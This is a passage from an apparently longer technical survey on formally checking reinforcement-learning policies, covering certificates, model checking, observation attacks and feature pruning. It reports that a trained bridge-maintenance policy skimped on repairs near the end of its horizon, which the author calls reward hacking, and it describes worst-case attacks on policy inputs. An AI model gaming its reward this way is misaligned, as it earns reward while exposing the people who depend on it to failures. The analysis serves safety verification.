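| 1.5 | 0.944 · V(x) | 17.1 | 0.9414 |
| 1.9 | 0.984 · V(x) | 89.4 | 0.9888 |
| 1.94 | 0.990 · V(x) | 103.4 | 0.9903 |
| 2 | V(x) | 128 | none, as V no longer falls |

The true value is 0.9932. A base of 1.94 is enough to meet the requirement of 0.99. The proof takes one line of algebra instead of a system of equations, and the same line would work for a corridor with a million cells. The proof also covers the robot that tosses a coin before each step. V then falls half as fast, which halves ε but leaves p unchanged.

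The bound on the running time is much looser. With base 1.5, the smallest decrease is about 0.025, in cell 1, so the proof gives an upper bound of about 40 steps on the average run, whereas the true average is 8.8. This doesn't affect the proof, which uses only the fact that the bound is finite.

Powers of b can't prove a bound above 127/128, or about 0.9922, but other functions can. Let T(x) be the average number of steps left from cell x, and h(x) the hazard probability from the first section. The function h(x) + 0.00001 · T(x), divided by its value in cell 3, meets all four conditions and proves a bound of 0.9930. A smaller multiple of T gives a bound closer to the true probability. Building this function requires already knowing h, which is the answer, but the example shows that the gap in the table comes from the choice of function, not the method.

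### How a program finds a certificate

For a neural policy with real-valued states, nobody can guess V from a formula. Žikelić and colleagues represent V as a second neural network and search for it with a learner-verifier loop:

```
train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning
train V to meet the conditions at the points of a grid
repeat until the time runs out:
  check the conditions over the whole state space
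  if they hold: return the policy, V and the proved probability
  add the points where the check failed to the training data
  make the grid finer
  retrain V, and also the policy unless the user has fixed it
return "unknown"
```

The learner minimises a loss with one term for each condition that can fail. One term penalises initial states where V is above 1, and another penalises unsafe states where V is below 1/(1 − p). A third penalises states where V does not fall enough on average, and the learner estimates this average from a few sampled noise values. The first condition needs no term because the network's last layer can only output positive numbers. The loss also penalises large Lipschitz constants in both networks.

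A loss of zero is not a proof, because training uses only finitely many states and samples. The verifier has to cover all the states in between. For the initial and unsafe regions, it uses interval propagation, which takes a small cell of states, with a lower and upper limit for each variable, and calculates limits for each layer of the network in turn. For example, if x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, then a unit that computes 2x − y has a value between 1 and 4. The limits on the last layer show whether V can exceed 1 anywhere in an initial cell, or fall below the threshold anywhere in an unsafe one.

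The expected decrease is harder to check, since it involves the policy, the physics, the noise and V together. The verifier tests it at grid points, where every state lies within a distance τ of some point, and demands a margin that covers the states nearby. Let L_f, L_π and L_V be the Lipschitz constants of the environment model, the policy and V. Moving from a grid point to a state at distance τ changes the action by at most L_π · τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ, and V in the next state by at most L_V times that amount. V in the current state changes by at most L_V · τ. The total is τK, where

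K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

If V falls on average by more than τK at a grid point, it therefore also falls on average at every state within distance τ. Suppose L_V = 2, L_f = 1 and L_π = 3, which gives K = 10, and V falls from 0.5 to an average of 0.45. Then τ must be less than 0.005 around this point. To bound the average, the verifier divides the possible noise values into small ranges, finds the highest value V could take after noise from each range, and adds these values weighted by the probability of each range.

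A failed check returns counterexamples, such as a grid point where V does not fall enough, and the learner trains on them in the next round. If no certificate passes within the time limit, the loop returns "unknown", which does not show that the policy is unsafe. A successful proof covers only the physics and noise in the model. A later section discusses how much of the proof still holds when these are wrong.

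### The 2022 results and the repair test

Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on three tasks with two-dimensional states. In the first, a system with simple linear motion and limited controls has to reach a region around the origin. The second is an inverted pendulum with noise, and in the third an agent has to reach a target while avoiding two obstacles. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each attempt could take up to three hours. The table compares the highest reach-avoid probability that the loop proved with that of an older method, which first trains a ranking supermartingale without regard to the unsafe region and then calculates a probability from it.

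| Task | Ranking supermartingale | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

Training V for arrival and safety together thus gives much better bounds, but they are still low for tasks this easy. In the linear system, runs start within 0.05 of the target region and more than 1.1 away from the unsafe region, and the noise moves the state by at most 0.01 per step. A sensible policy would almost never fail, so most of the 6.7 per cent gap between the bound and 100 per cent probably arises because the proof underestimates the policy's chance of success.

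The policies in this table had 100 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning before the loop adjusted them further. In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues gave each policy only 20 rounds. They first held the policy fixed and trained only V, which amounts to verifying the policy as it is. They then let the loop change the policy as well.

| Task | Policy unchanged | Policy adjusted too |
|---|---|---|
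| Linear system | failed | 96.7% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 80.9% |
| Inverted pendulum | failed | failed |

The loop failed on all three tasks when the policies were left unchanged, and succeeded on two when it could adjust them. Žikelić and colleagues describe this adjustment as repairing unsafe policies. But a failure means that the loop ran out of time, which can happen because the policy is bad or because a good policy has no certificate that the network can learn and the grid can confirm. The experiment does not separate these causes. The pendulum result shows that the loop needs a reasonable starting policy.

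This is the paper's most important result for anyone who wants to check a finished policy. COOL-MC computes a probability for a trained network without changing it, whereas this loop mostly succeeded by producing a different network. The new network has a proof, but the loss contains no term for the original reward, so it may be slower or use more energy than the old one.

### Logarithmic certificates

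The threshold 1/(1 − p) makes high probabilities expensive to prove. V has to climb from at most 1 in the initial region to at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe one. If d is the shortest distance between the two regions, then

L_V ≥ (1/(1 − p) − 1) / d.

For p = 0.999999, V has to rise by almost a million over that distance. A steep V makes K large, which requires an extremely fine grid.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the logarithm of the certificate instead. Their function, here written G, must be at most 0 in the initial region and at least log(1/(1 − p)) in the unsafe region. Its slope therefore only has to reach log(1/(1 − p)) / d.

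| Probability to prove | Smallest Lipschitz constant of V, for d = 1 | Smallest Lipschitz constant of G, for d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 9.2 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 | 13.8 |

In the corridor, the logarithm of V(x) = bˣ⁻³ is (x − 3) · log b, a straight line in x. With b = 1.9, the logarithm rises by 0.64 per cell, while V rises by 42 between cells 9 and 10.

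The expected decrease condition becomes

log E[exp(G(next state))] ≤ G(x) − ε,

where E is the average over the noise. It is tempting to ask only that the average of G falls, but this would prove false statements. In the corridor, the average of (x − 3) · log b falls at every step for any base above 1, because the robot moves left more often than right. Base 3 would then "prove" a reach-avoid probability of 0.9995, which is above the true 0.9932. The condition with the exponential inside the average is stricter and correctly rejects every base from 2 upwards. (A remark in the paper that it is easier to satisfy appears to be a slip.) If G meets the three conditions, exp(G) is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the earlier proof applies.

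Doing the grid check on the logarithmic scale as well allows a coarser grid. If G changes by at most τK between a grid point and a nearby state, exp(G) changes by at most a factor of e^(τK). The margin is then proportional to V instead of a fixed amount large enough for the steepest part of V. Badings and colleagues give an example with p = 0.9999 and G = 5, which corresponds to V = 148.4. With K = 20 and τ = 0.001, the logarithmic check passes if the average of V after one step is below 145.5. The ordinary check would subtract 200 and require the average to be below −51.6, which is impossible because V is positive. To be no stricter than the logarithmic check, the ordinary check would need a grid about 68 times finer in each dimension, or about 4,600 times as many points in two dimensions.

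### Smaller Lipschitz constants for the same network

The second improvement concerns the networks themselves. Computing a network's smallest Lipschitz constant is intractable in general, so Žikelić and colleagues multiply together one constant per layer, which can be far too high. Take a network with inputs x and y and the output

max(0, 4x − y) + 2 · max(0, y − x).

Changing x by 1 can change the two hidden units by 4 and 1, a total of 5. Multiplying this by the larger output weight, 2, gives a bound of 10 on the change in the output. This bound is too high because it applies the weight 2 to both units, although the unit that changes by 4 has an output weight of only 1. Badings and colleagues work backwards from the output and weight each unit by how much it affects it, which lowers the bound to 6. They also use the fact that a ReLU unit computes the average of its input and its input's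 absolute value, so half of the signal passes through unchanged. Together, the two ideas give 4, the smallest possible bound for this network.

The calculation takes 0.2 seconds, and the loop repeats it for every candidate. A specialised solver needed 0.5 seconds for a first answer that was on average 40 per cent larger, and usually more than 100 seconds to find a better one.

The loop also refines the grid more selectively. If the check fails at a point, the verifier first tests whether the point itself breaks a condition. If it does, a finer grid cannot help, so the loop retrains the candidate. Otherwise, the verifier divides only the cells where the check failed.

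### What the improved loop proved

Badings and colleagues compared their loop with their own implementation of the 2022 method on the same computer. They tried probabilities from 0.8 to 0.999999, with ten random seeds and 30 minutes per attempt. In the table, a probability counts as proved if at least eight of the ten attempts succeeded.

| Task | Highest proved by the 2022 method | Average time for 99.9999% with the new method |
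|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9%, in 699 s | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | 175 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 80%, in 721 s | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 80%, in 252 s | 137 s |

For the linear system, the new method took 47 seconds to prove a probability bound of 80 per cent and 42 seconds to prove one of 99.9999 per cent. Simulation needs more runs as failures become rarer, so certificates have their clearest advantage over it when failures are rare.

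The number of state dimensions still severely limits the method. On two tasks with three-dimensional states, it proved probability bounds of 99.9999 and 99.99 per cent, each in under eight minutes on average. On a four-dimensional task it proved a bound of 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes, but only for 5 of 10 seeds. The proof has no step limit, but it needs a grid that grows with the number of dimensions, as it does for interval MDPs.

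This loop also updates the policy, although the paper's title refers to policy verification. Badings and colleagues therefore say that they effectively solve the problem of finding a policy that meets the requirement. The 99.9999 per cent figure applies to the final policy rather than the starting one. To test how much the starting policy matters, they trained it with four other reinforcement-learning algorithms, for between 10,000 and 1 million steps. Most attempts succeeded, but no single set of training settings worked for all tasks. The loop tended to take slightly longer for policies with more prior training, which they suggest may be because those policies were over-trained to maximise reward.

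### Continuous time

The methods so far assume that time advances in steps, but a pendulum moves continuously and noise acts on it all the time. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, describe such systems by a stochastic differential equation. It has a drift f, the direction in which the state moves on average, and a diffusion g, the strength of the noise. "Average after one step" no longer makes sense, so the certificate's average rate of change has to be negative instead. For a single variable this rate is

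f(x) · V′(x) + ½ · g(x)² · V″(x).

The second term is there because V is curved. Noise pushes the state up and down equally often, but if V curves upwards, the resulting increases in V are larger than the decreases.

The two kinds of proof are not interchangeable, as a continuous version of the corridor shows. The walking robot's position changes by −1/3 per step on average, with a variance of 8/9. If the continuous system uses −1/3 as its drift and 8/9 as g², the function e^(kx) falls on average for every k below 0.75. It would then prove reach-avoid probabilities of up to about 0.9947, which is correct for the continuous system but too high for the robot that moves in whole steps. Conversely, Neustroev and colleagues point out that a proof for a step-by-step approximation gives no guarantee for the continuous system.

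Their certificate also covers staying in the goal region after arrival, as a balancing robot must. It uses two pairs of levels. The first pair bounds the chance of reaching the goal safely, as 1 and 1/(1 − p) do above. The second, lower pair bounds the chance of leaving the goal again after V has fallen far enough.

This method certifies a given policy without changing it. A ReLU network has no usable second derivative, so V uses smooth units, and the verifier applies interval propagation to the derivatives too. The experiments cover two tasks with two-dimensional states. In the first, a neural policy controls an inverted pendulum, and the loop needed about three verification rounds of 15 seconds each. In the second, a simple formula steers two fluctuating quantities towards zero, and the loop needed about eleven rounds of 21 seconds each. The pendulum is the only case in these studies where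 a neural policy received a certificate without adjustment.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, remove the separate verifier. They divide the state space into cells, use interval propagation to bound the worst violation of each condition in every cell, and train V to reduce the sum of these bounds. When the sum reaches zero, no state in any cell can violate a condition, so V is a valid certificate. To limit the number of cells, they split only those with the largest violations and later merge neighbouring cells. The method works for systems with up to five dimensions and can train the policy together with V. They recommend this joint training because existing policies often fail to reach high probabilities, and a failed check doesn't show how to improve them.

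For ten dimensions or more, they replace the cells with randomly sampled states. The guarantee is then that, with high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space, about which nothing is known. This does not by itself bound the probability that a run fails. For example, every run may have to cross a doorway that takes up far less than a thousandth of the space, and V could rise there every time.

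### Requirements about infinite runs

Some requirements cannot be met by reaching a goal once. A patrol robot might have to keep returning to its charging station forever, or a controller might have to answer a request every time it is made. Such requirements belong to the class of ω-regular properties, which includes everything expressible in linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements about infinite runs. All ω-regular properties can be built from conditions of the form "if a run visits region A infinitely often, it must also visit region B infinitely often." For the patrol robot, A would contain every state and B only the charging station.

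A certificate for one pair is a nonnegative function W that falls by at least ε on average in A outside B, and does not rise on average in states outside both. In B it may rise by any amount. Since W can't drop below 0 and can rise on average only in B, a run that keeps visiting A must also keep returning to B. The proof also needs an invariant, a set of states that contains all the runs.

Until recently, the number-valued certificates for these properties were sufficient but not necessary, so a system could meet the requirement and still have no certificate. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, give the example of a gambler at a casino that lends to its customers. The gambler bets 1 dollar at a time on a fair coin, with no upper limit on winnings, and eventually falls into debt with probability 1, but the average time until this happens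 is infinite. As the proof above showed, a certificate whose average falls by a fixed ε implies a finite average time, so no such certificate exists for this gambler.

In May 2026, Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues published the first number-valued certificates for ω-regular properties that are complete on countably infinite state spaces, such as the whole numbers. A certificate exists for every requirement that holds with probability 1, and when the probability is lower, certificates exist for values arbitrarily close to it. The proof splits each requirement into two simpler ones, that the run eventually enters a region it can never leave and that it behaves correctly there. This split also works for real-valued states, but the complete certificates for entering a region do not yet extend to them. Completeness guarantees that a certificate exists but does not provide a way to find it.

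### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already estimate a function that resembles a certificate. This value function gives the total future reward expected from each state under the policy, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a suitable reward, the value function contains a valid certificate.

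The idea is easiest to see for a goal that the policy reaches with probability 1 and never leaves. Give a reward of 1 for every step in the goal and 0 elsewhere, and multiply rewards by a discount factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. Write v(s) for the value of state s. Outside the goal there is no immediate reward, so v(s) equals γ times the average value after one step. The average value after a step is therefore v(s)/γ, which is higher than v(s). With γ = 0.99 the value rises by about 1 per cent per step. No value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so

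W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − v(s)

is never negative and falls on average until the run reaches the goal. To keep the fall above a fixed ε, the average time to the goal must have an upper limit that holds for all the relevant starting states.

For general pairs A and B, Abate and colleagues offer two rewards. The first also rewards states from which the run will never visit A or B again, so it is practical only if these states are known. The second can be defined from the requirement alone. It rewards visits to B, penalises visits to the rest of A, and applies the discount only in those states. It assumes that the average number of visits to A before the next visit to B is bounded. If these assumptions are hard to verify, one can still calculate W and prove the result by checking that the certificate's conditions hold.

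These certificates apply only to requirements that hold with probability 1. The walking robot reaches its goal safely with probability 0.9932, so its task has no such certificate, although there is one for the statement that every run ends.

Abate and colleagues tested both rewards on a 20×20 grid with walls, where an agent moves as intended with probability 2/3 and otherwise slips sideways. For each of eight requirements, they took one policy that always meets it and one that sometimes fails. They computed the value functions exactly by solving linear equations. All eight good policies received valid certificates, and the conditions failed for all eight bad ones. PRISM confirmed that every good policy meets its requirement with probability 1 and gave probabilities between 0.02 and 0.83 for the bad ones.

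On a finite grid like this, PRISM gives the answer without a certificate. The approach would be more useful for continuous states, where a neural network would have to approximate the value function from sampled runs. A small error in the network could violate the decrease condition even for a policy that always succeeds. Abate and colleagues leave open how to diagnose and correct such errors.

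## Using checked probabilities to test robustness and feature reliance

The methods so far produce a probability, a bound or an estimate for one policy. Exact checking can also compare two policies by measuring how the result differs after a change to the policy's inputs or to the network itself.

This comparison is arguably the most useful result. The hazard probability of 0.0068 in the corridor is only as reliable as the assumed slip rate of one in three. But if a policy fails twice as often in the same model when it misreads the date, it has a weakness that may matter outside the model too. In the bridge study, *COOL-MC*, Gross argues that a small model can therefore help debug policies trained in much larger environments.

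### Altering or lumping a feature

A feature is one of the values that make up a state, such as a taxi's fuel level. The 2022 paper *COOL-MC* defines two ways to change a policy's input for a chosen feature. We can write a state as (q, i), where i is the value of that feature and q is everything else.

Feature remapping shows the policy an altered value μ(i), while the environment keeps using the true one:

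τ(q, i) = π(q, μ(i)).

The new policy τ still picks one action per state, so the result is a Markov chain with a single probability.

Feature abstraction sorts the values into groups. In each state, it allows every action that the policy would take for some value in the same group:

τ(q, i) = { π(q, k) : k is in the same group as i }.

This policy is permissive because it can allow several actions in one state. Applying it therefore produces an MDP instead of a Markov chain, and the model checker computes the lowest and highest probability. Under a remapping that keeps each value within its group, the trained policy always picks one of the allowed actions, so the resulting probability lies between these bounds.

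The paper's example is a taxi whose tank holds up to 10 units of fuel. One remapping shows the policy every level from 6 to 10 as 6, so a taxi with a full tank acts as if it had 6 units left. Model checking then computes the probability that the taxi runs out of fuel and the probability that it finishes two jobs. This could help a manufacturer that wants to use one policy in cars with different tanks.

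Abstraction is useful for modelling a car whose fuel gauge can't tell levels 8, 9 and 10 apart. If the policy would refuel at 8 but drive on at 9 and 10, the permissive policy allows both actions at all three levels. For the two trained taxi policies, the best-case and worst-case results were closer together when the group of fuel levels started higher and so contained fewer values.

### Hiding the wet floor in the corridor

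The corridor policy walks in every cell, so hiding the robot's position would change nothing. For an example where the policy does use a feature, suppose the floor is wet or dry at each step with equal probability, and the robot can see which. "Walk" slips with probability 1/6 on a dry floor and 1/2 on a wet one, so the average is still 1/3. A new policy walks when the floor is dry and waits when it is wet.

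This policy's steps slip only one time in six, so each cell towards the hazard adds five times as much probability as the one before. From cell 3, the hazard probability is

(5³ − 1)/(5¹⁰ − 1) = 124/9,765,624 ≈ 0.000013.

| What the policy sees | Hazard probability | Probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The true floor | 0.000013 | 0.99999 |
| Always "dry" | 0.0068 | 0.9932 |
| Always "wet" | 0 | 0 |
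| "Wet" and "dry" lumped together | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.99999 |

If the policy always receives "dry", it walks on every floor, and the hazard probability rises about 540-fold, to 7/1023. If it always receives "wet", it never moves. The effect of hiding a feature therefore depends on the value that replaces it.

The worst-case probability of reaching the hazard from cell 3 is 0.3, which arises when the robot walks only on wet floors and so moves left and right equally often. This requires the choice of action to depend on whether the floor is actually wet. A robot that can't see the floor can't choose this way, and its hazard probability never exceeds 0.0068. The permissive worst case is therefore right for a sensor that may fail at the worst possible moments, but too pessimistic for a missing sensor.

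### Small errors in what the policy observes

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) used permissive policies to measure how much observation errors can change the probability of a chosen property. All features are whole numbers, and in every state one feature may appear up to ε above or below its true value. The permissive policy allows every action the network would take for at least one of these values. A policy is (ε, α)-robust for a property if no such errors can change the property's probability by more than α.

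| Task | Feature with errors | ε | Property | No errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | fuel level | 2 | runs out of fuel with a passenger aboard | 0 | 1.00 |
| Taxi | "done" signal | 1 | drives a passenger around forever | 0 | 0.44 |
| Collision | position of an obstacle | 1 | collides within 100 steps | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Smart Grid | non-renewable output | 1 | blackout within 100 steps | 0.02 | 0.97 |
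| Stock Market | selling price | 1 | goes bankrupt | 0 | 0.81 |

The paper prints 0.1 and 0.2 as the error-free values for collisions and blackouts, but the differences it reports imply 0.01 and 0.02. Four of the five worst cases are above 0.8, so policies that almost never fail with correct observations can fail most of the time with wrong ones. However, the observation errors are fairly large for such coarse scales, since two units of fuel are a fifth of the taxi's tank.

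Gross and colleagues also tried errors from a standard method that uses the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small input changes. These errors raised the fuel probability only to 0.25 and the bankruptcy probability to 0.08, so testing with one kind of error can miss most of the danger. However, the worst case assumes that someone who knows the model chooses the error at every step, and ordinary sensor faults are closer to random. In the wet-floor corridor, a sensor that is wrong 5 per cent of the time raises the hazard probability from 0.000013 to 0.000028, far below the worst case of 0.3.

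As a defence, the researchers trained the taxi policy for another 5,000 episodes with errors in the "done" signal. Gradient-based errors in that signal had raised the probability of driving around forever to 0.19, and after retraining they had no effect. But checking the other features showed that the same kind of error in any of them now changed the probability by 1, the largest possible amount.

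Much other work on robustness checks whether a small change to a single input can change the network's output. If no allowed error changes any action along the policy's runs, the probability can't change either, and Gross and colleagues note that earlier researchers proved this for the game Pong. But if some actions do change, counting them does not show how much harm they do. In the wet-floor corridor, a test on single inputs would count mistaking wet for dry and mistaking dry for wet as one changed action each. The first mistake makes the robot walk when it should wait, which raises the hazard probability, while an occasional mistake of the second kind only delays it.

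### Removing a feature from the network

Pruning changes the network instead of its inputs. In *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) set all the weights leading out of one input to zero and recheck the policy. This has the same effect as remapping every value of that feature to 0.

In the collision task, pruning the agent's own horizontal position lowered the probability of avoiding a collision for 100 steps from 0.68 to 0.25. Pruning the passenger's horizontal position in the taxi task, or the selling price in the stock market task, left the probability of success at 1. When pruning a feature leaves the probability unchanged, Gross and Spieker conclude that the feature does not influence the property.

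A drop like the one from 0.68 to 0.25 shows that the policy depends on the feature under this particular change. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the policy doesn't depend on the feature, because errors in a feature may be dangerous even when removing it is harmless. In the 2022 study, errors of 1 in the selling price could bankrupt the trader with probability 0.81. The two studies trained separate policies, so their results don't contradict each other.

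Testing features one at a time can also miss a policy's reliance on them when they are correlated. Suppose the corridor robot has a camera and a humidity sensor that always agree about the floor, and it walks only if both report "dry". Fixing either reading at "dry" changes nothing, because the other sensor still stops the robot on wet floors, so someone who tested each sensor separately would conclude that the policy ignores the floor. Fixing both readings at "dry" multiplies the hazard probability by 540.

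This can complicate a real analysis, as in the sepsis study. Gross combined pruning with permutation ranking, which shuffles one feature's values between states and counts how often the policy's action changes. The policy relied mainly on the doses a patient had already received, rather than on the patient's changing condition. Gross warns that such a rule could fail outside the training data. But the model has only 716 clinical conditions, so past doses may be enough to identify the condition, which would explain how the policy could reach the best possible survival probability. Real patients who have received the same doses can be in very different conditions, so the warning is reasonable even though the check can't confirm it.

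Large robot policies have no finite model to check, but simulation allows the same comparison. *PruneCheck* (2026), which studies policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements, warns that pruning by published importance scores can make a working robot fail. It recommends running the whole task with and without each component. One policy pruned in this way succeeded in 91.8 per cent of 500 simulated episodes, compared with 93.0 per cent before pruning.

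### Ordering blood platelets

Donated platelets last about five days, and a blood bank has to order them before it knows the demand. In the platelet study, *COOL-MC*, Gross modelled a regional bank in the Netherlands with a demand of about 144 platelet pools a week. The model counts in units of four pools, and the store holds 30 units. Each state records the day of the week, the stock in each of five age groups and any pending order. The policy can order as many units as fit in the store on weekdays, but it can't order at weekends. Average demand ranges from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. The bank hands out the oldest stock first. Training penalised a missing unit five times as heavily as an expired one.

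The policy was a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. Its induced chain had 5,209 states, compared with 1.68 million in the MDP. Each day takes two steps, one for the order and one for the demand. Within 200 steps, or 100 days, the bank ran out of stock with probability 0.029 and filled its store with probability 0.0105. The probability of running out without the stock first falling below 5 units was 0.015, so about half of all stockouts came from a single day of high demand.

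Pruning the freshest age group raised the stockout probability by 1,048 per cent, to about a third. Pruning the next-freshest raised it by 883 per cent. Pruning the oldest group had the largest effect on the probability of a full store, raising it by 37 per cent, to about 0.014. Gross concludes that the policy uses information about fresh stock to prevent shortages and about old stock to prevent a surplus.

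The direction of the first result is surprising, though, because a network without this input acts as if there were no fresh stock and would be expected to order more and run out less often. The store's limited capacity might explain this, since the model forbids orders that do not fit. If COOL-MC replaced each forbidden order with the first allowed action, as in the bridge study, the replacement would be an order of zero units. The pruned policy could then have ordered too much, received nothing and run out. Counting the forbidden orders would show whether this happened.

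Pruning the pending-order feature changed neither probability. In this model, yesterday's order has already arrived as fresh stock when the policy places the next one, so the feature gives the policy no new information. Gross suggests that the policy had learned to choose orders from the stock alone, but the feature would be redundant whatever the policy had learned. Permutation ranking still found states in which this feature had the most influence on the network's choice. These may be the steps at which demand arrives, when the policy has nothing to decide and the network's output doesn't affect the bank.

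Gross also replaced every order of 14 units with one of 6. The policy places such orders in 11.8 per cent of the states it can reach, yet the stockout probability fell only from 0.029 to 0.0287, and the probability of a full store from 0.0105 to 0.0103. Gross infers that the policy orders 14 units when it already has plenty of stock. The small changes could also mean that the bank rarely enters these states, since their share of reachable states can differ from the share of time the bank spends in them.

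### Maintaining three bridges

The bridge study, *COOL-MC*, covers 20 years. Each bridge has a rating from 0 (failed) to 9 and starts at 7, 8 or 9. Without repairs it loses at most one point a year. Every year the policy chooses no action, a minor repair, a major repair or a replacement for each bridge, at a cost of 0, 1, 2 or 4. The bridges share a budget of 10, which renews every four years. For each year without a failure, the reward is 1 minus a twelfth of that year's cost. Gross took some of the deterioration rates from earlier work and made up the rest, so the absolute probabilities are of little use as estimates for real bridges.

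Under the trained policy, a network with four hidden layers of 512 units, a bridge failed with probability 0.0355. At least one bridge fell to a rating of 2 or lower with probability 0.119, and the probability that the budget ran out was about one in a million. The lowest achievable probability is 0 in each case. Gross then changed the policy's inputs or actions.

| Change | Property | Before | After |
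|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge 1's rating shown in three levels only | a bridge fails | 0.03547 | 0.03542 |
| Year always shown as one of the last four | a bridge fails | 0.0355 | 0.0754 |
| Every replacement turned into a major repair | a bridge fails | 0.0355 | 0.0355 |
| Every minor repair turned into a major one | the budget runs out | 0.0000012 | 0.000022 |
| Budget year always shown as the third of four | the budget runs out | 0.0000012 | 0.0000049 |

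The second row shows the most serious fault. A repair in the last few years lowers the reward, while a bridge failure after year 20 carries no penalty, so training encouraged the policy to spend less on maintenance near the end. When the policy's input always indicated that the end was near, failures became twice as likely. Gross calls this a form of reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designer did not intend. Showing the policy years from an earlier budget cycle left the failure probability unchanged, so false dates in general do not explain the increase.

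Gross concludes from the first row that inspectors could rate bridge 1 on a coarse scale. This conclusion holds for the trained policy as long as the other two bridges are still rated precisely. The probability in the last row rises fourfold but stays below one in 200,000, so the increase matters less than it might seem.

Gross also used gradients to measure how strongly the network responds to each feature, averaging over the states of the chain. Bridge 1's rating scored 2.09, compared with 1.28 for bridge 2 and 0.88 for bridge 3. It ranked above bridge 2's rating even when only bridge 2 was in poor condition. Gross sees a bias towards bridge 1 that may leave bridge 3 without enough attention.

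Another possible explanation is that the policy repairs bridge 3 regularly and so depends less on its rating. The policy's most common action, chosen in a third of the states, is to order minor repairs for bridges 1 and 2 and a major repair for bridge 3. Computing a separate failure probability for each bridge would show whether bridge 3 is worse off. The gradients also don't show how precise a rating must be, since bridge 1's rating had the highest score of the three, but coarsening it barely changed the failure probability.

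### Comparing activity inside the network

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compare a network's internal activity across groups of states. They first verify a property and collect the states the check covered. They then run the network on these states and build a graph from the correlations between the activity of each pair of units. One algorithm ranks units by their links to other well-connected units, and another finds communities of units that tend to be active together.

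For a taxi policy, they compared 12 states from checking that it finishes one job with 206 states from checking that it finishes two. Both properties held with probability 1. The communities overlapped by about 97 per cent, which suggests that mostly the same parts of the network handle both tasks. But the highest-ranked unit was in the first hidden layer for one job and in the third for two jobs.

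The ranking also covers the input features. For finishing two jobs, the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs ranked highest. Pruning these inputs lowered the probability of finishing both jobs from 1 to 0.25, which is the chance of guessing the right destination out of four. For finishing one job, the top features were the fuel level, the destination's horizontal position and the number of completed jobs, and pruning them lowered the probability to 0.

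Gross and Spieker take these drops to confirm that the graph identifies the relevant features. But they pruned the top features together and report no comparison with low-ranked ones, so pruning other features might have caused similar drops. The correlations are also calculated from only 12 states, and with so few data points, two unrelated units show a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, roughly one time in ten. The pruning results are therefore better evidence than the graph.

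### Testing explanations written by language models

Some researchers ask a language model to explain why a policy chose an action. The explanation may sound plausible and still be wrong. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests the language model on facts that an explanation would rely on, such as which action is best in a state, how likely success is from there, or which of two states is safer. The model checker Storm serves as the oracle, the software-testing term for a source of correct answers, and a program compares its answers with the language model's.

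The tests covered seven small tasks and three open-weight models as explainers, with 20 states for each type of question. The reasoning model Qwen3.5 scored 0.85 on average, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70 and the small Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43. Random answers scored 0.51. A good average can hide a poor result on an individual task. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the well-known puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but only 0.59 on a job-scheduling task, where random answers scored 0.53.

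Gross and Spieker chose questions they expected to be hard based on the checker's results. This selection worked only modestly, with scores lower than on randomly chosen states in 75 comparisons, higher in 61 and equal in 84. The smallest model scored below random guessing on the selected questions, but on randomly chosen states it scored 0.55, about the same as guessing.

The correct answers describe the best possible behaviour in the environment, not why the policy acts as it does, so Gross and Spieker treat passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. In the corridor with two sensors, a language model might generate the explanation that the robot waited because its camera showed a wet floor. The floor is wet and waiting is safer, but a robot that responds only to the humidity sensor would have waited too. Testing the explanation would require changing the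 camera's reading, keeping the humidity reading fixed, and checking the policy again.

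## What a checked probability says and leaves out

Suppose that the environment model is exactly right. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, describe this as a central assumption of classical probabilistic model checking. Even then, "the failure probability is at most 0.01" is short for a longer claim. For the corridor robot, the full claim is:

> If the robot starts in cell 3, always takes the action the network scores highest, and moves as the model describes, the probability that it ever enters cell 10 is below 0.01. Calculated with exact fractions, the probability is 7/1023.

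Changing any part of this claim can change the answer. The policy includes the network, the rule that turns its scores into an action, and any shield or substitution rule that can override that action. The start state matters because the same robot reaches the hazard with probability 15/1023, or 0.0147, from cell 4, so the claim is true for cells 1 to 3 and false for cells 4 to 9. The horizon matters because the robot would meet a limit of 0.005 over the first twenty steps but not over the whole run. "Failure" means only entering cell 10. The arithmetic includes the network's own calculations, which a proof may treat as exact although the computer rounds them.

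### What each kind of result can settle

The methods in the earlier sections cover different sets of runs, and a bad or missing result means something different for each.

| Result | What it covers | Error that remains within the model | Meaning of a bad or missing result |
|---|---|---|---|
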